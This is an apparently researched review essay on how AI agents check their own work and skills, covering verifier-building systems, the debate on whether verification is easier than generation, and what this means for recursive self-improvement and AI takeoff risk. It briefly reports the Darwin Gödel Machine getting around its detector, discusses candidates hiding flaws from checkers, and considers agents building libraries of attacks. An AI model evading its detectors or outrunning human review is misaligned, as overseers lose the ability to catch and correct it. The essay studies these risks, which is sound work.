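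| Starting library | Compared with | Gain on APEX-Agents | Gain on SpreadsheetBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | No skills | 11.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Human-written | The same library before learning | 6.8 points | 3.7 points |

The library that started empty also ended up better than the human-written one on both benchmarks, and the library that started from human skills did best. Many of the new skills were specific, such as checking that a growth rate covers the years in its label. In separate runs on the two benchmarks, the model also learned not to treat a recalculation as confirmation just because it matched the answer all its attempts gave.

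This is good evidence that an agent can extend its own ability to check. The model stayed the same, and the skills were reusable and helped on new tasks without a grader. But learning them depended on detailed marks from outside, just as the trained verifiers described earlier needed known answers. The method is also expensive because it needs ten attempts at each task. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $40 for each set of ten.

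In *VeriEvolve*, Li and colleagues had agents write the verifier themselves. For each task, a model creates example results, some correct, some nearly right and some clearly wrong, and then writes a program that must tell them apart. This program stays fixed while the system searches for a better way to do the task. Afterwards, the system can compare a correct result from a stronger model with a wrong one that the program accepted, and use the difference to improve the program.

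On 30 tasks involving files and folders, GLM-5.2 went from 6 correct results to 18, and Claude from 27 to 30. On 122 previously unseen results, the programs accepted 41 of the 47 correct ones and only 3 of the 75 wrong ones. Passing therefore raised the odds that a result was correct by a factor of about 22, compared with 1.4 for OpenSkill's self-written tests. The tasks were very different, but one likely reason is that a program can inspect every file directly. For three of 21 database tasks, the system could not build a verifier because it could not observe enough of what counted as success.

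The benchmark's own verifier still decided which of the agent's programs were good enough to use, identified the wrong results they had accepted, and confirmed the correct results used for repairs. All 30 programs for the file tasks were good enough to use, so selecting programs made no difference there. An agent can therefore build a useful verifier by itself when the results are easy to observe. However, 3 of the 21 results that the programs accepted from GLM-5.2 were wrong, and the system needed outside help to find them.

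### Verifiers that improve without outside marks

Some systems try to do without marks altogether. *Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called UCoE, which creates its own test cases by damaging good answers. It takes a response and removes something the task required, adds an unsupported claim, or inserts irrelevant material. Nobody needs to know whether the original response was correct, because the damaged copy should be worse in that one respect.

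The system proposes several verifier programs, each combining a model's scores on different criteria, and tests them on these pairs. It chooses the program whose lowest accuracy on any kind of damage is highest. Suppose one program picks the undamaged response 95%, 90% and 55% of the time for the three kinds of damage, and another picks it 80%, 78% and 75% of the time. The first has the higher average, but the system chooses the second because its lowest accuracy is 75% rather than 55%.

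The chosen verifier then finds the weakest point in a draft, has the agent repair it, and picks either the draft or the revision. The agent can store a general version of the repair for later tasks only if the verifier picks the revision. From time to time, the system proposes new verifiers based on recent work, and a new verifier can replace the current one only if it does better on the damaged pairs.

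Across six open-ended benchmarks, UCoE's responses beat ordinary ones in the final evaluation 59.00% of the time with Qwen3-8B and 57.19% with Qwen3.8-27B, where 50% would mean no difference. On three benchmarks with checkable answers, the average score rose from 36.06% to 38.48%. Most of the benefit came from repairing the current response. Changing the verifier and storing repairs contributed less.

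UCoE uses no reference answers, but it gets some outside help. People chose the three general kinds of damage, and the system found further criteria by comparing the agent's responses with a larger model's. The damaged pairs can't include mistakes that nobody thought of. For example, a verifier might detect that an invoice report is missing a date, yet still accept 4 March in place of 3 April.

Xu and colleagues also derive how much a better verifier can contribute. Let *q* be the share of pairs in which one response is adequate and the other is not. If the verifier used to pick the adequate one with probability *p*, and now does so with probability *p′*, then

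gain in adequate responses = q × (p′ − p)

If the draft and revision differ in this way 30% of the time, raising the verifier's accuracy from 60% to 70% produces only three more adequate responses per hundred. If the agent never produces a better revision, a better verifier does not help. This was roughly true of the agents in the research study, which received correct rejections but could not write a better paper.

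*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of improvement without marks. In its system, an Actor does the task and an Evaluator checks the result by opening files or looking up records. Both run on the same fixed model, but the system can rewrite the instructions and skills of each.

In each round, the Actor makes two attempts and the Evaluator inspects them. If the system has proposed a new Evaluator, the new Evaluator inspects the same attempts, and a reviewer compares the two reports. The new Evaluator takes over only if the reviewer prefers its report regardless of which report comes first. A new Actor must produce an attempt that the Evaluator prefers to the other attempts and to the best earlier result. After three rounds, the system returns its best result.

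The table gives average scores over three runs using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. AutomationBench tests office workflows, τ³ Banking tests customer service, and GDPval tests professional documents. The last column gives results for a different search method that had access to the benchmark's scores.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Best of six attempts | Evaluator never changes | Full system | Search with benchmark scores |
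|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 22.3% | 31.2% | 35.4% | 37.0% | 42.6% |
| τ³ Banking | 35.1% | 40.5% | 47.1% | 49.5% | 56.4% |
| GDPval | 70.8% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 82.4% | 83.6% |

The full system achieved much of the improvement that the search with true scores did. However, most of this came from making several attempts, inspecting them carefully and improving the Actor. Letting the Evaluator change added only 1.3 to 2.4 points, about as much as scores varied between runs. The effect is probably real, since scores rose on all three benchmarks.

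In another experiment, which isolates the Evaluator better, Lin and his co-authors gave its first and last versions the same six attempts at each AutomationBench task. The last version's choices were correct 4.6 percentage points more often. The Evaluator had therefore become better at recognising good work without anyone telling it which attempts were correct.

It did so mainly by learning where to look for evidence. In one marketing task, the Actor reported that a contact sheet was unavailable, but the Evaluator found a way to retrieve it. The system then told the Actor how to do this, and told the Evaluator to check similar claims in future. Better inspection could reveal facts in the environment that the model had missed. Asking a model to reconsider an answer with no new evidence, by contrast, did badly in the early experiments on self-correction.

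The system still made mistakes when it misread the evidence. In one finance task, the Evaluator mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose a wrong result, an error much like the invoice agent's. Excluding ties, about 22% of the changes to the Actor that the system accepted made its work worse. An agent that built up a permanent library this way would need a way to find the harmful changes later.

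Lin and colleagues have not tested that case. Their system starts each task from scratch and discards the skills it wrote for the last one, so neither its improved checks nor its mistakes can accumulate.

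## Whether verification is a hard limit, and what follows for AI risk

Checking a completed Sudoku is easier than completing one. If checking were always easier than generating, an agent that could write a good skill could also tell that the skill was good, and checking would rarely limit the agent. The rule holds exactly for some problems, but people disagree about how far it extends.

### Is checking easier in principle?

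In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, a yes-or-no problem is considered easy if a computer can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. These problems form the class P. Another class, NP, contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check that quickly. One example is whether a large Sudoku has a solution, where the evidence is a completed grid. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are outside P, and so are easy to check but hard to solve, though nobody has proved it.

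In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth (2022) points out that NP includes only problems with easily checked answers, so it can't show that verification is easier than generation for all problems. His counterexample is writing a program that eventually halts. Anyone can write one, but no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

A commenter on the post replied that a requester doesn't have to judge every possible program. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches high and receives one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts can reject any unclear case and ask for another. The requester can also ask for evidence. If the evidence is a claim that the program halts within a certain number of steps, anyone can check the claim by running the program for that many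 steps, as the newsletter Computer Things explains.

An agent can use the same approach with skills. Suppose it writes 1,000 skills, 600 of them good, and a very strict gate accepts 10% of the good ones and 0.1% of the bad ones. The library receives about 60 good skills and probably no bad ones. The agent has to propose more skills to get the same number of good ones, which takes little compute. But some kinds of skill, such as advising on which suppliers to drop, may never produce clear evidence of whether they work, and a strict gate will reject all of them.

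Moser and colleagues prove that requesting more proposals can't always work. No search program can always finish, always find an improvement when one exists, and never accept a bad change, even if it needs to find only one improvement and can read the code that generates the proposals. The proof uses the same kind of candidate as their proof about gates. All the other proposals are copies of the current agent, so requesting more would only produce more copies. A search program can still avoid every bad change if it is allowed to miss some good ones.

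### Candidates that hide their flaws

Rejecting unclear cases helps less when a candidate may contain a hidden flaw, because the flawed candidate will look clearly acceptable. Another comment on Wentworth's post argues that checking is hardest here, because the verifier has to rule out every possible trick while an adversary needs only one that works. On this view, reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error.

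The first commenter answered that delegating work to an AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching a problem. That may be enough for a single piece of work, especially if the worker has a reason to fear being caught. It is less reassuring for a skill library, because if a check catches half of the bad skills, the agent will keep reusing the other half.

The commenter also argued that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, so a second AI could search for flaws and report them. Someone else objected that finding and fixing one flaw after another never shows that none are left.

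Few skills are deliberate attacks, but the Darwin Gödel Machine got around its detector, which shows that the adversarial case can matter even when the developer intends no deception.

Even a perfect check may not help much if, like a proof checker, it gives no partial credit. Keles uses the example of factoring a large number, where it is hard to tell from a wrong answer how to improve it, and concludes that the limit is "verifiable progress".

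### Judging results instead of skills

An agent can gain from skills that were never screened, so the strong claim, that its gains cannot exceed its ability to check, is literally false. In experiments by Shang and colleagues, a library of 179 such skills raised success on short requests by eight points. A more serious version of the claim is that an agent can't improve *reliably* beyond what it can check. There are at least three ways an agent might get around this limit.

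An agent could keep several versions of a skill, use them all on real jobs, and drop the ones with the worst results. Someone would still have to judge the results, even though nobody would have to judge whether each version was correct. Suppose one version of a date function stops to ask when a date is ambiguous, and another guesses. If the company using the agent counts only interruptions as failures, the agent will keep the version that guesses.

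With this method, the company would also need about 1,250 uses of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that one succeeds 75% of the time and the other 70%. At fifty British invoices a month, the 2,500 uses would take over four years, and the worse version would be making mistakes throughout.

Repeated selection also makes it more likely that a version wins by luck, as in the winner's-curse experiments. Lu therefore limits the total risk of error across all comparisons. One way to stay within this limit is to test the old and new versions on the same fresh tasks and allow for differences between the test and real use. This makes selection more reliable, but each comparison uses up new tasks.

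### Borrowing checks from people and the world

An agent can also rely on checks that it could not carry out itself, and in practice most do. According to *Veritas* (2026), all existing systems that improve their own code or tools use a verifier that someone built beforehand. If a task has no verifier, someone has to write one first, which is slow and expensive.

People can check work that no program can, but they have limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the code. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April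 2026.

The company reached its target after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The company increasingly used AI to review the code as well.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
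| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Combined with the growth in volume, these shares imply that human reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. But the number with no human review grew roughly ninefold.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and bug fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures can miss defects that take longer to appear and code that becomes harder to maintain. The study shows that human review failed to keep up, but not how much that mattered. It also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and set no limits on its use. An agent that asked people to approve its new skills would also depend on scarce human attention.

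Users can check an agent's work too, but they report only the faults they notice, usually after those faults have caused trouble. Tests in the physical world are harder to cheat on, but may take years, as clinical trials do. Catalini suggests in *Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity* that realistic simulations could one day replace such tests, making verification as fast as computation. Someone would first have to check each simulation against the real world, and its errors could mislead every agent that used it.

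### Adding up many cheap checks

A third approach is to use many unreliable checks and take a majority vote. Lu proves that this works under certain conditions. If each check is wrong at most a third of the time on any given candidate, and the checks are independent, the chance that a majority of *N* checks is wrong is at most

e^(−N/18)

With 83 checks, the error is guaranteed to be below 1%. The vote makes verdicts more reliable, but it does not enable the verifier to accept solutions to additional tasks.

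The conditions are hard to meet because repeated judgements by one model share its misconceptions, and voting increases the error rate when most of the verdicts are wrong. Moser and colleagues also prove that no randomised check that always finishes can keep its error rate to a third or less on every possible program. If one could, a computer could try all of its random choices and use the results to build the perfect gate that they had already shown to be impossible.

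All three methods can take an agent beyond what its model could judge alone, but each still needs reliable evidence. If that evidence counts as checking, the strong claim becomes much harder to refute and also much less informative.

### Why the limit might slow runaway growth

The dispute matters for AI risk because some researchers fear that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build successively better AI systems, could become too fast for people to control. If an agent can reliably keep only what it can check, adding tools and notes should not make a fixed model capable of much more than it can check.

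*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) states as a law that "Verification, not capability, sets the frontier". It ranks 22 domains on a five-step scale by how hard their results are to check. Of the 55 self-improvement loops it found, 53 were in the three easiest steps, and eight domains had none. The number of loops in a domain correlated at −0.75 with the difficulty of checking. But the count may have the same bias as Wei's benchmark evidence, since researchers choose where to build such systems. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), also finds stronger self-improvement where verifiers are reliable, but describes this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

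Slow checks could also limit the speed of growth. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the time needed to complete each round of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. If every round had to wait for a year-long trial, there could be only ten rounds in a decade. Growth could still be very fast if each round brought a larger improvement than the last.

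This reassurance has two weaknesses. First, developers may not wait for the checks. The company that He and colleagues studied let more and more code through without human review. An agent with unchecked additions may be unreliable, but it can still do damage. Second, the model may not stay fixed. If an agent's tools help researchers train a better model, that model may be able to write and check things the old one could not.

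### Why growth might come first where it matters most

The opposite argument is that software and hacking skills are among the easiest to check, and that progress in them could be especially dangerous. An agent can test in minutes whether a program runs faster, and it can test an attack on a copy of the target system. A commenter on Wentworth's post similarly argues that when a security flaw is disputed, whoever claims to have found it can prove it by carrying out the attack.

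Defences are harder to check than attacks. One success shows that an attack works, but a defence has to hold against attacks that nobody has tried. An agent could therefore build a reliable library of attacks more easily than one of defences. It could also use its attacks to find weaknesses for developers to fix, but that would not show that a system was safe.

Catalini considers AI research the clearest case where easy checks could allow a rapid takeoff, because benchmarks can grade results instantly. But benchmarks can do this for only some AI research, and none could have graded the two papers that experts rejected in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

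In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help more with work that takes few resources to check, such as making finished models run more efficiently, than with work that takes many, such as designing new model architectures. In their model, this could produce a "growth spurt" that ends when the slower work becomes the bottleneck. Suppose two necessary parts of training each use 50 units of computing power. If AI cuts one part's use to a tenth, the total falls from 100 to 55. Even if that part needed no computing power, the total would fall only to 50.

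They think a "narrow" acceleration, in fields like software, games and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than one across the whole economy. A narrow acceleration could still be dangerous, because sudden gains would leave less time to put safeguards in place, and a small technical lead could become a large difference in power between companies or countries.

### How strong the feedback is now

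Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration, without more researchers or computing power. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability > 1

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. One analysis puts the return to research effort at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimates the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability at about 6.5. For the product of these two figures and the effect of capability on research productivity to exceed 1, that third figure must exceed 1/6.5, or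 about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would therefore have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

They estimate that the actual figure is roughly 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out to a compounded gain of about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required them to become about nine times as productive.

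The fourfold figure comes from engineers' own reports, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. If so, the true rate is even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they believe the effect has been growing. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the recent rate would be 19%, which is above the threshold. The estimate is therefore some evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun over this period as a whole, and weak evidence about what will happen next.

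It also concerns the whole process of building new models. It can't show how much agents gain from writing their own skills, or how much of the shortfall is due to checking.

### Would growth spread to fields that are hard to check?

The two views of risk depend partly on whether progress in easily checked fields would spread to others. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that it would. The essay is about a shortage of training data, but some of its arguments also apply to checking. Once AI systems surpass human experts, they will have no better human work to learn from and will have to create their own challenges. The essay argues that they can, because difficult challenges are easier to construct and check than to solve. This is a version of the rule that Wentworth disputes.

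The essay accepts that such bottlenecks would slow progress, but argues that progress could still accelerate if they slowed every step by the same proportion. If successive improvements would have taken 12, 9 and 7 months, making each take 50% longer gives 18, 13.5 and 10.5 months, so each step is still shorter than the last. But checking may become a greater burden as models improve, since Song and colleagues found that larger models make mistakes that are harder to detect. If this left the first step unchanged but made the second take 1.5 times as long and the third 2.25 times as long, the steps would take 12, 13.5 and almost 16 months, and progress would slow down.

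Forethought's essay also predicts that AI systems working inside a data centre could discover a much more efficient way to learn, which would then work on real jobs. As evidence, it cites a learning algorithm that mastered both chess and Go, and the transformer, which was designed for text but also works for images and sound. Chess and Go both have a clear winner, so they are weak evidence about fields with no clear measure of success. The transformer is a better example of an idea spreading beyond its original use. A more efficient learner would need fewer examples of good advice about suppliers, but it would still need some way to tell which advice was good.
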